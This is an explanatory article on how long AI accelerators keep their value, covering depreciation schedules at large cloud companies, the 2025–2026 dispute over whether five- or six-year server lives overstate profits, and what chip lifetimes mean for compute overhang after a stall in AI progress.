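# How Long AI Chips Keep Their Value: Depreciation Schedules, Obsolescence and the Compute Left Over After a Stall

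## AI chips, depreciation and compute overhang: the background

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence. Large technology companies spread the cost of these chips over five or six years in their accounts, but investors and researchers disagree about how long the chips stay useful. Their useful life affects those companies' profits. It also matters for AI forecasting, because it affects how much computing power would be left if AI progress stopped for a few years and then started again.

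### What the chips do

AI chips are usually called accelerators. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, while an accelerator performs a huge number of multiplications and additions at the same time. This suits AI models because they consist of large grids of numbers, and training or running a model mostly involves multiplying those grids together. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, which were developed from graphics chips, and Google's TPUs.

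*What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that roughly 20 million accelerators had shipped by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Accelerators therefore cost money to run as well as to buy, so an owner may have reason to retire one that still works.

AI developers need accelerators for research, training models and running the finished models in products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its numbers step by step to improve its outputs. The largest training projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results constantly over a fast network, so developers prefer to train on large sets of identical, recent chips.

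Inference is running a finished model to answer users' requests, with the numbers in the model held fixed. Each request needs only a few chips, and a provider can send different requests to different machines, some of them several years old. A chip that no longer suits the largest training runs can therefore still be used for inference. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, said in CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the most demanding customers want the newest chips, but many other uses can run on older ones. He also said that customers' need for computing power, once concentrated at the start of a model's life, now continues for as long as the model is in use. CoreWeave profits if he is right, but the direction of the change is plausible. If inference makes up a larger share of the world's AI work, there will be more work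 for old chips.

### Chip generations and the H100-equivalent

Nvidia designs its AI chips in generations. The recent ones are Volta (whose main chip, the V100, came out in 2017), Ampere (the A100, 2020), Hopper (the H100, 2022), Blackwell (the B200, 2024) and Rubin, which began reaching cloud companies in 2026. CoreWeave got its first Rubin system running in the second quarter of that year.

Each generation of AI chips costs more per chip but less per calculation. Nvidia's flagship sold for $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet by Epoch AI's figures the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier. Some of this progress came from storing numbers in 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink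 the numbers further.

Because the generations differ so much, a plain count of chips says little about computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, defines it by peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count as less than one H100 each. Epoch AI converts 147,645 A100s from early 2022 into 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about 0.32 per chip. Measuring in H100-equivalents also captures growth that a chip count would miss. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPUs by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65%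 to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents are based on peak speeds from specification sheets, but inference also depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips. When Epoch AI took memory and links into account, it found that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone. The newest chips may therefore be further ahead of the old ones, at least for running agents, than their H100-equivalents indicate.

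The other weakness is that Epoch AI's totals don't subtract chips that have been retired. This hardly matters while sales grow fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate chips from the last two years make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold. But if sales levelled off, old chips would become a large part of the total, and the world's computing power would start to depend heavily on how quickly owners retire them.

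### Depreciation

A company that buys an accelerator for $40,000 pays at once but spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the chip. It records the chip as a $40,000 asset and charges part of the cost against its profits each year, which is called depreciation. Under the straight-line method, the charge is the same every year. If the company expects to get nothing for the chip at the end, the yearly charge is the cost divided by the number of years.

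| | Charged over four years | Charged over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Value in the books after two years | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Value in the books after four years | $0 | $20,000 |
| Value in the books after eight years | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the chip brings in $12,000 a year after electricity and other running costs. The company reports a profit of $2,000 a year from it on the four-year schedule and $7,000 a year on the eight-year schedule, though the chip and the cash are the same. If the chip keeps earning that much for eight years, the total profit is also the same, $56,000, and the schedules differ only in when the company reports it.

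If the chip stops earning after four years, the company on the eight-year schedule will have reported $28,000 of profit and will still value the chip at $20,000 on its books, though the chip is now worthless. It must then record the $20,000 as a loss all at once. That leaves a true profit of $8,000 over the four years, much less than the company had reported to its shareholders.

In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a 2025 article from Princeton University's technology policy centre, Kshirsagar uses the example of Microsoft with about $40 billion of computing hardware. The annual depreciation expense is about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years, and $6.5 billion if Microsoft spreads the cost over six. Kshirsagar believes the chips last one to three years, a claim at the core of a 2025 dispute over whether big chip buyers were overstating their profits.

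A depreciation schedule is a forecast by the company's managers, and it doesn't affect how the chip performs. An accelerator with a book value of zero does as many operations per second as it did on the day it arrived.

### Overhang, stall and stranded compute

The idea of a compute overhang, where "compute" means computing power, comes from AI forecasting. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the research group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software for them. The owners of the first such system could divert existing hardware to it, and there would soon be many copies. If the software instead came first, while the hardware it needed was still expensive, powerful systems would remain rare for a time.

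People now use the term compute overhang more broadly, for computing power that developers aren't using for their most capable systems but could suddenly switch to them. This includes computing power that already exists and any that somebody could buy quickly. Accelerators used for inference can be part of an overhang if their owner could move them to a training run.

In business, "overhang" can also mean unsold goods. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* used the word this way in late 2026 when it reported a "sudden overhang of supply". Unsold servers can be part of a compute overhang too, since a developer could buy them for a large run, but plenty of the hardware in a compute overhang is fully booked.

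An overhang can arise from a stall, a period in which the largest training runs stop growing. The cause may be technical (bigger runs no longer give better models), financial (investors stop paying for them) or legal (governments limit their size). During a stall, people can still use existing models, researchers can still look for better methods, and factories can still ship chips. If chips keep shipping, the gap widens between the largest run anyone carries out and the largest the installed chips would allow. When the stall ends, developers could close that gap in one jump instead of in yearly steps, which is why overhangs come up in debates about pausing AI development.

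A stall could also leave stranded compute, meaning installed accelerators that no longer earn what their owners planned on. Suppose a company borrowed money to buy chips, expecting to rent them out at $3 an hour, but can now get only $1. If electricity and upkeep come to 50 cents an hour, the company will keep the chips running, because the remaining 50 cents is better than nothing. It may still go bankrupt, in which case the chips would pass to somebody else in working order and at a low price.

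People disagree about whether such leftovers would be worth having. After the telecommunications bust of 2001, buyers got optical fibre cheaply from bankrupt companies and could use it for decades. Kshirsagar expects nothing similar from AI chips, because a newcomer with three-year-old chips could not compete with established companies that run the current generation. That is reasonable while the established companies keep upgrading, but in a stall they might stop, and old chips would then face much weaker competition.

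### One chip, four lifetimes

If accelerators stay useful for only two or three years, an overhang might shrink during a stall, because most of the chips in place at the start would be of little use by the end and only continued buying could replace them. If they stay useful for much longer, each year's new chips would add to the old ones, so an overhang might build up and progress could resume sharply.

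The lifetime of a chip can mean at least four things. Its book life is the number of years over which its owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Its physical life is how long it works before it fails permanently. Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run, where that cost includes what its power and data centre space could earn if used for something else. Its frontier life is the time from its release to its last use in training one of the largest models.

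Nvidia's A100 shows how widely these can differ. A company that bought A100s at their release in 2020 and depreciated them over six years has written their value down to zero or soon will. An A100 also runs at about a third of the speed of an H100 and does about a third as much work as a B200 for the same electricity, so second-hand A100s ought to be cheap.

Customers still rent older AI chips. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told investors in August 2026 that the company had recently signed an A100 contract that extends into 2029, at what he called an attractive price. The contract outlasts a six-year depreciation schedule for any A100 that went into service before 2023. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites it as evidence that chips can make money nine years after deployment, a slight overstatement because the nine years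 run from the model's launch and CoreWeave may have installed these chips later. Ekrem Sarı, who tracks the posted rental prices of 17 GPU models, still listed the even older V100 in November 2026.

The A100, however, no longer appears to be used for the largest training runs. In 2025, Epoch AI examined which chips had trained models that ranked among the ten largest at release. It treated a chip's frontier life as over once seven months had passed without such a model, because 95% of the gaps between successive models on the same chip had been shorter than that. By this test, the A100's frontier life had already ended. The typical frontier life for chips since the V100 was just under four years, but during that period a developer who wanted to train a larger model could nearly always buy a newer chip.

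## Book life: how companies set depreciation schedules

Book life is the easiest of a chip's lifetimes to look up, because companies listed in the United States publish the figure for their servers. Auditors check that managers have good reasons for the figure they choose, but no rule sets it for any kind of chip.

### The American accounting rules

A company records a server at cost and starts depreciating it once it is ready for use, as Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* describe. An accelerator in a half-built data centre therefore keeps its full book value, even if a better chip comes out in the meantime.

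Managers estimate a server's book life from their company's plans for it. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that book life is neither a physical property of the hardware nor a constant across the industry. Two companies can buy the same chip on the same day and correctly choose different book lives. One may replace its chips after four years because it rents them to customers who want the newest model, while the other may use its chips internally and keep them for six.

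The managers also estimate the residual value, which is what they expect to get for the server when they dispose of it. The company depreciates only the cost minus this amount. If one company plans to sell a $40,000 accelerator for $16,000 after three years, it charges $24,000 over that period, or $8,000 a year. Another company plans to keep the same accelerator for six years and then scrap it, so it charges the full $40,000 over six years, or about $6,700 a year. The first company's book life is half as long, but its yearly charge is only 20% higher. Cooper uses this point to argue that differences in book life can look more important than they are. The argument depends on old chips selling for a good price, because a company that expects nothing for its three-year-old chips would have to charge about $13,300 a year.

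Next, the company chooses how to spread the charges over time. Large cloud companies generally use the straight-line method. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that this is a convention and that US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years.

Managers can revise a book life when they learn something new. The rules treat this as a change of estimate, so the company leaves its past accounts alone and spreads the remaining book value over the remaining years. A $60,000 server with a six-year life and no residual value depreciates by $10,000 a year, so its book value after two years is $40,000. If the company then cuts the total life to five years, it must charge the $40,000 over the remaining three, and the yearly charge rises to about $13,300. A five-year life from the start would have meant $12,000 a year,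 so by the new estimate the profits of the first two years were $2,000 a year too high. The company corrects this only through the higher charges in the remaining three years.

The rules also require a company to test whether an asset has lost value when there is a warning sign, such as a sharp fall in its market price or a plan to use it differently. The company adds up the cash it expects the asset to bring in over the rest of its life, after running costs. It doesn't discount that cash, so a dollar in four years counts the same as a dollar today. If the total is less than the book value, the company writes the asset down to its fair value, which is roughly what a buyer would pay for it. Otherwise, it records no loss.

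Suppose a group of servers has a book value of $60 million and three years left to run. If the company expects $21 million a year from them, the total is $63 million, so it records no loss even if a buyer would pay only $50 million. If it expects $19 million a year, the total is $57 million, which is less than book value, and the company has to write the servers down to what a buyer would pay. If that is $45 million, the loss is $15 million. A modest fall in expected income can therefore trigger a large loss. Companies also test assets together when they can't separate their cash flows, so income from profitable machines can offset shortfalls from unprofitable ones in the same group. The absence of write-downs is therefore weak evidence that chips are still worth their book value.

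The international accounting rules used in Europe and many other places require a company to depreciate each significant component of an asset over its own life. An aircraft's engines and airframe, for example, may have different lives. US rules allow this approach but don't require it. Suppose a $100,000 AI system consists of $60,000 of accelerators that will last four years and $40,000 of other equipment that will last nine. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years, so the yearly charge is $16,700 if the company treats the system as one asset. With separate components, the charge is $19,400 a year for the first four years and $4,400 a year after that. Using a single six-year life therefore makes the early charges too low, even though six years is a fair average. Cooper doesn't find the companies' book lives unreasonable, but considers the lack of a component requirement in US rules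 a more serious problem than the lives themselves.

### Server lives since 2020

The big buyers have all lengthened their server lives since 2020. The table follows the changes in their filings.

| Company | Earlier life | Changes | Latest published life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 years | 4 from January 2020, 5 from January 2022, 6 from January 2024, 5 for some equipment from January 2025 | 5 to 6 years (December 2025) |
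| Microsoft | 3 years | 4 from July 2020, 6 from July 2022 | 2 to 6 years (June 2026) |
| Alphabet | 3 years | 4 from January 2021, 6 from January 2023 | 6 years (December 2025) |
| Meta | about 4 years | 5 by 2024, 5.5 for most servers from January 2025 | 5.5 years for most servers (2025) |
| Oracle | 4 years | 5 from June 2022, 6 from June 2024 | 6 years (2025) |
| CoreWeave | 5 years | 6 from January 2023 | 6 years (2025) |

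Most of these extensions came before AI chips made up much of the companies' spending. Alphabet decided on six years in January 2023, according to its *FAQs and General Information*, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its evidence must have come mainly from ordinary servers. Six years may also turn out to be right for accelerators, but the original decision is weak evidence for that.

The figures in the table are for servers in general, and none of the companies gives a separate life for accelerators. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft gives servers and network equipment a range of two to six years, which fits almost any view of how long an AI chip lasts. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, had to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to estimate its age. The fact that old chips still work doesn't show whether the depreciation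 is right or whether the chips earn enough. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) argues that investors need enough information to test those two things separately.

The 2026 filings from Microsoft and Alphabet contain no new server lives. Alphabet (2026) listed several accounting policy updates in its second-quarter report, but none concerned servers. Microsoft (2026) did extend the life of its data centre and office buildings from 15 to 25 years, a change it announced on its July earnings call and applied from the financial year that began that month. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the change would have little effect on the year's operating income.

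The change had a much bigger effect on the company's reported investment. Under US rules, a long lease counts as a form of purchase if it covers most of a building's life, and companies commonly draw the line at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. Many of Microsoft's future data centre leases will therefore no longer count as capital expenditure. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's figure for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion for this reason, with no change in its spending. Estimates of growth in the world's computing power need to account for this if they are based on capital expenditure.

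### Amazon and Meta go different ways

At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it depreciates some of its equipment, while Meta lengthened the period for most of its own. Critics of the industry's accounting have cited the contrast as a sign that companies choose whatever period suits them.

In January 2024, Amazon lengthened the depreciation schedule for its servers from five years to six. A year later it moved a subset of its servers and networking equipment back to five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning. The company didn't say which machines were in the subset. They may have been mostly accelerators, or may have included ordinary servers that it wanted to replace sooner to make room.

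Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early. A company that does this has to charge the equipment's remaining book value over the short time it will still be in use. A server with three years left and a book value of $30,000 would normally add $10,000 to the next year's depreciation. If the company plans to switch it off in three months, it charges the full $30,000 in those three months, less anything it expects from a sale. According to *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025), early retirements cost Amazon $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, and the company expected them to reduce its 2025 operating income by another $600 million.

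Amazon expected the shorter lives to reduce its 2025 operating income by $700 million, but they added $1.4 billion to depreciation and took $1.0 billion off net income. The final figures include equipment bought during 2025, which probably accounts for much of the difference. On the day it shortened these lives, Amazon also raised the life of its heavy equipment, which includes data centre infrastructure, from ten years to as many as thirteen. So its managers weren't simply becoming more cautious about all its assets.

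In January 2025, Meta (2025) announced a useful life of 5.5 years for certain servers and network assets, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, found in Meta's filings that the change lowered depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 per share.

That is a lot of money for an extra six months, and part of the reason is that accounting rules spread a server's remaining book value over its new remaining life. Going from 5 to 5.5 years lowers the yearly charge on a new server by 9%. But a four-year-old server that cost $50,000 would have $10,000 of book value left, which Meta would have charged within a year and can now spread over eighteen months. The charge for the next twelve months falls by a third, to $6,700. The longer life therefore has its largest proportional effect on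 the oldest machines, and part of the 2025 gain is a cost moved into 2026.

The two companies changed their estimates in opposite directions, but the estimates are still close. Amazon went from six years to five for part of its equipment, and Meta went from five years to 5.5 for most of its own. Amazon rents computing power to outside customers, who can move to a rival with newer chips, whereas Meta mostly uses its machines for its own products and can give old ones easier work. Cooper thinks differences like these can justify different useful lives, which seems right, though one or both companies may still have chosen badly.

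Cooper also argues that managers have an incentive to choose realistic useful lives, because setting too long a life leads to higher charges or disposal losses later, which they must explain to investors. He cites Amazon's $920 million charge. The incentive is probably weak while a company is growing quickly, because by the time a mistake shows up, the old machines are a small part of a much larger fleet and the company can absorb the loss. Cooper himself notes that companies may leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors.

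### What the choice does to $100 billion of servers

If a company buys $100 billion of servers with no residual value, its straight-line depreciation is $33.3 billion a year over three years, $20 billion a year over five, or $16.7 billion a year over six. Shortening the life from six years to five, as Amazon did for some equipment, adds $3.3 billion a year, and shortening it from six to three doubles the charge. The investor Michael Burry's estimate that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 reflects differences of this size across several companies and several years of purchases.

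The company could also keep the six-year life and charge more of the cost in the early years. One way to do this is the sum-of-years-digits method. The company adds up the numbers from one to the length of the life, which for six years gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. It charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the last. For an asset with a life of *N* years:

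charge in year *t* = (cost − residual value) × (*N* − *t* + 1) ÷ (*N* × (*N* + 1) ÷ 2)

The yearly charges on the $100 billion, in billions of dollars, are then:

| Year | Straight-line, 3 years | Straight-line, 5 years | Straight-line, 6 years | Sum-of-years-digits, 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
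| 4 | 0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 4.8 |

In the first year, the sum-of-years-digits charge is closer to the three-year straight-line charge than to the six-year one. After three years the company has charged $71 billion and has $29 billion left on its books, compared with $50 billion left under the six-year straight-line method. Someone could therefore agree with the companies that servers last six years and still think their current depreciation is much too low. Zeoli (2026) takes roughly this position in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* He thinks that AI chips physically last longer than either side in the dispute assumes but earn most of their money early, which no hyperscaler's schedule reflects.

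### Why depreciation lags behind a growing fleet

When a company's purchases grow quickly, its depreciation is small compared with what it spends, whatever book life it uses. Suppose a company doubles its spending on servers each year, from $10 billion to $80 billion, and then holds it at $80 billion. It charges a full year of straight-line depreciation in the year of purchase. In billions of dollars:

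| Year | Spending on servers | Depreciation, 6-year life | Depreciation, 3-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 25.0 | 46.7 |
| 5 | 80 | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| 6 | 80 | 51.7 | 80.0 |
| 7 | 80 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 80 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| 9 | 80 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

In year 4, the company on the six-year schedule spends $80 billion and reports $25 billion of depreciation. Its spending then stops growing, but its depreciation more than triples over the next five years. On the three-year schedule, depreciation catches up with spending in two years.

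The hyperscalers are early in this process. Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about twice what it spent in the first half of 2025. Its depreciation rose by 43%, to $13.6 billion. The spending equaled 35% of its revenue, and the depreciation equaled 6%. These figures include buildings, which have much longer lives than servers, but the gap would be large even without them.

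The original cost of the servers, network equipment and software on Microsoft's books rose from $132.8 billion to $215.9 billion in the year to June 2026. The company's total depreciation was $15.2 billion in the 2024 financial year, $22.0 billion in 2025 and $34.3 billion in 2026. It rose from about 8% of revenue in 2025 to about 10% in 2026, so depreciation has begun to catch up with the spending.

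Unfinished projects also delay depreciation. According to the National Law Review, by late 2025 the hyperscalers had more than $100 billion of assets under construction that they were not yet depreciating.

Growth can also make depreciation look small against revenue, if chips earn more when they are new. For example, a server that costs $6,000 and lasts exactly six years would carry a depreciation charge of $1,000 a year. Suppose it brings in $3,000 in its first year and $500 less in each year after that, for a total of $10,500. A company with equal numbers of these servers at every age would report depreciation equal to 57% of its revenue. If the company instead doubled its purchases every year, most of its servers would be new and near their peak revenue, and depreciation would be only 39% of revenue. The company would look much more profitable, even though its servers were no better and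 the six-year book life was correct in both cases.

In the example, the sum-of-years-digits method would remove this distortion, because the depreciation charge would fall in proportion to the server's income and stay at 57% of revenue at any rate of growth. Real income won't decline so evenly. But the example supports Zeoli's view that growth is making the hyperscalers' profit margins look better than they are, even if six years is a reasonable life.

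If a stall stopped the growth in purchases, depreciation would keep rising for several years as the average chip got older, and reported profits could fall even if customers paid as much as before. That would put pressure on managers to buy fewer new chips, though not to switch off the ones they had.

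## The argument that five or six years is too long

Accounting writers and short sellers (investors who bet on falling share prices) were the first to doubt the longer server lives. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, recalls arguing in July 2024 that six-year lives might prove unsustainable as data centres moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. The short seller Jim Chanos questioned the depreciation of AI chips in July 2025. Kshirsagar made a fuller argument in October, as did Michael Burry, known for betting against US housing before the 2008 crash, in November. Burry's posts turned a niche accounting concern into an industry-wide debate.

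### Kshirsagar's argument about competition

Kshirsagar argues that a chip's useful life is one to three years because heavy use wears it out and better chips make it uncompetitive. He supports the first claim with an estimate from an unnamed Google engineer, and the second by noting that Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, runs models four to five times as fast as an H100. This is thin evidence for such a short life. The speed ratio doesn't show that the H100 has stopped earning money. Kshirsagar invited corrections when he published the article, and two months later AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) gave his estimate as two or three years.

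The more original part of Kshirsagar's article is about competition. He argues that long depreciation schedules make AI services look cheaper to provide than they are. Microsoft could therefore support low prices at its partner OpenAI for the three to six years before the full cost of the chips reached Microsoft's accounts. Kshirsagar calls this an accounting subsidy. By the end of that period, customers would have built their systems around OpenAI's models and signed long contracts, and a newcomer would struggle to win them over even with better technology.

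But a depreciation schedule doesn't give a company any cash. Microsoft pays for its chips in full whichever schedule it uses. A longer schedule can support low prices only if managers set prices by their reported margins, or if investors provide cheaper funding because of them. The effect on investors is most plausible for companies that borrow heavily. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told AFP that shorter lives could make borrowing more expensive for Oracle and CoreWeave, but that he wasn't worried about Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If Luria is right, the subsidy is weak at Microsoft, the company Kshirsagar uses as his example.

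### Burry's argument

Burry made his case on X, where he called the extension of useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers*. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nvidia's product cycle is short. Burry's post put it at two to three years, and by then Nvidia had already moved to a new generation every year.
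2. Once a better chip is available, the old one soon earns too little to be worth running.
3. A depreciation schedule should follow what the chip earns.
4. Companies with five- or six-year schedules therefore charge too little now and overstate their profits.

Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Roytburg (2025), in *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports that this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

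Hardly anyone disputes that Nvidia releases chips quickly, but customers can keep using a chip after the next one launches, so the argument depends on how soon an old chip stops earning money. *The Depreciation Battleground*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, explains Burry's reasoning that each generation now does much more work for the same running cost, so old chips may no longer justify their electricity and space. The lifespans of past chips would then be a poor guide, because those chips faced slower competition.

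Burry cited an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said he didn't want to build a huge amount of capacity for one generation of chips because the next would need different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that Microsoft's six-year schedule was fiction. MBI Deep Dives saw only ordinary caution about buying too much at once. That is the better reading, because a company can spread its purchases over several generations and still run each for six years.

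A remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supports Burry's case more strongly. AFP reports that in March 2025 Huang said nobody wanted Hopper chips once Blackwell was out, and that Hopper was fine in some circumstances but "not many". Huang was selling Blackwell at the time. By November, when Nvidia had to reassure nervous investors, it emphasised how long old chips stay useful.

### Testing the $176 billion

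A rough calculation shows what Burry's estimate depends on. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) gives a figure of about $250 billion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2024, and AFP gives about $400 billion for 2025. If half of that spending goes on computing hardware, as Kshirsagar assumes, hardware accounted for about $125 billion in 2024 and $200 billion in 2025.

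If a company buys $6 billion of hardware, it charges $1 billion a year on a six-year schedule and $2 billion a year on a three-year one. Suppose three years is the true life. The six-year schedule then understates depreciation by $1 billion in each of the first three years and overstates it by $1 billion in each of the next three. For a company that buys hardware every year:

understatement = (hardware bought in the latest three years − hardware bought in the three years before) ÷ 6

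Burry made his estimate before anyone knew how much companies would spend in 2026. If hardware purchases had stayed at $200 billion a year, the figures in billions of dollars would be as follows, counting only purchases since 2024:

| Year | Bought in the latest three years | Bought in the three years before | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 525 | 0 | 88 |
| 2027 | 600 | 125 | 79 |
| 2028 | 600 | 325 | 46 |
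| Total | | | 213 |

With a five-year schedule instead of a six-year one, the total falls to $140 billion. The companies use lives of five to six years, and Burry's $176 billion is about halfway between the two results, so his arithmetic is reasonable if chips last three years.

Spending then grew much faster than this. Tully cites a Bloomberg estimate of $650 billion for 2026. The next table shows the total understatement for 2026 to 2028, in billions of dollars, at both levels of spending, and includes a true life of four years.

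| Life in the books | True life | Spending stays at $400 billion | Spending rises to $650 billion in 2026 and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3 years | 213 | 338 |
| 5 years | 3 years | 140 | 240 |
| 6 years | 4 years | 150 | 213 |

One extra year of actual chip life reduces the largest total by $125 billion. In May 2026, the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, a research arm of the bank, identified chip life as the most influential assumption in its analysis of AI investment.

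The formula also shows that the understatement depends on growth. If a company buys the same amount of hardware every year for six years, the two sums in the brackets become equal and the understatement disappears, even if the chips last only three years. The company's books would still overstate what its chips are worth, but its yearly profits would be right. This explains why Kshirsagar expects the subsidy to last only three to six years. If purchases fell in a stall, the six-year schedule would produce higher charges than the three-year one, so companies that had overstated their profits in the boom would report lower profits than they would have on the shorter schedule.

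The Economist ran a similar test in September 2025. Roytburg reports that a three-year schedule would have cut the combined pre-tax profits of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by $26 billion a year, or about 8%, and that a two-year schedule would have cut them by twice as much. These amounts are smaller than Burry's, probably because the companies owned much less AI hardware then than they will in 2028. The Economist reached its headline figure, a $4 trillion loss in the companies' market value, by assuming that depreciation keeps pace with Nvidia's yearly launches. Few critics go that far, although Richard Jarc of Uncovered Alpha puts the economic life of a GPU at one or two years.

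### Whether old chips still earn

Nvidia answered Burry in a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts. Reuters' *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (2025) describes the memo as a point-by-point rebuttal. Nvidia defended schedules of four to six years as based on "real-world longevity and utilization patterns", as quoted in Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*. The company said customers still kept A100s busy five years after their release, and that the chips had "strong contribution margins".

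A contribution margin is what remains of a chip's revenue after the cost of running it, without counting the purchase price. Suppose a company bought a chip for $15,000 and depreciates it by $2,500 a year. In its fifth year the chip brings in $3,000 and costs $1,500 to run. The contribution margin is 50%, so the company should keep running the chip, but after depreciation it loses $1,000 on the chip that year. Nvidia's evidence, if accurate, shows that the A100's economic life is longer than three years, but not that the chip earns enough in its later years to cover straight-line depreciation.

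Burry replied that Nvidia had answered claims he never made. According to Deep News' *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo, Confirms Holding Put Options* (2025), he was worried about newer chips becoming functionally obsolete between 2026 and 2028, not about old chips that were still in use. The distinction is fair, since the A100 had two years before its successor arrived and newer chips may have only one. But his claim was a forecast that nobody could check in 2025, and he held options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell.

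Early evidence from the H100 goes against Burry's forecast. In December 2025 a CoreWeave executive said that many customers were renewing H100 contracts for several years at only 5% below the original price, according to Wallstreetcn's *Is the GPU depreciation too long?* (2025). The executive attributed this to engineers' familiarity with the chip and its mature software. In March 2026 Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, claimed that A100s and H100s still commanded 95% of their original value, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (2026) reports. He probably meant rental rates rather than resale prices, since the figure matches the 5% discount on renewed contracts. CoreWeave chose which contracts to talk about, and Webull notes that some market analyses had found falling prices for H100s rented without a long contract. Even so, customers wouldn't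 sign multi-year renewals for a chip they expected to be useless within months.

Intrator also said that most of CoreWeave's contracts run for five years. CoreWeave collects the agreed rent even if a much better chip appears in the second year, so it depends on market prices for only about a year of a six-year schedule. But the customer then bears the risk, and may be paying for an outdated chip in years four and five. If the customer runs out of money, CoreWeave bears the risk again. Jarc doubts that customers can keep paying, because he thinks a few companies are subsidising computing costs with investors' money. If he is right, old chips could stop earning money when that funding ends, whether or not Nvidia has released anything better.

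Hyperscalers can also move their oldest chips to bulk work that nobody is waiting for. MBI Deep Dives gives the example of YouTube, which could use A100s overnight to turn each new video into a list of numbers for its search and recommendation systems. An A100 does this work much faster and more cheaply than an ordinary processor, so it can be worth running even though newer accelerators are more efficient. It is less clear how much of this work exists, and companies will need a great deal of it to keep the chips bought in 2026 busy when they get old.

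### Whether depreciation should follow earnings

Burry is partly right that a depreciation schedule should follow a chip's earnings. US rules define depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation", according to an accounting guide that Usvyatsky quotes. A company has to spread the chip's cost sensibly over the years in which it benefits from the chip, but the chip's book value doesn't have to match its market value each year.

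Jim Morrow of Callodine Capital, an investor who shares Burry's view, told Roytburg that $35 billion of GPUs waiting for electricity lose a billion dollars a month in depreciation. That rate implies a life of just under three years. The owner's accounts would show no charge, because depreciation starts only when a machine is ready for use. The chips do lose value as they age without earning anything, but the accounts aren't designed to measure that loss.

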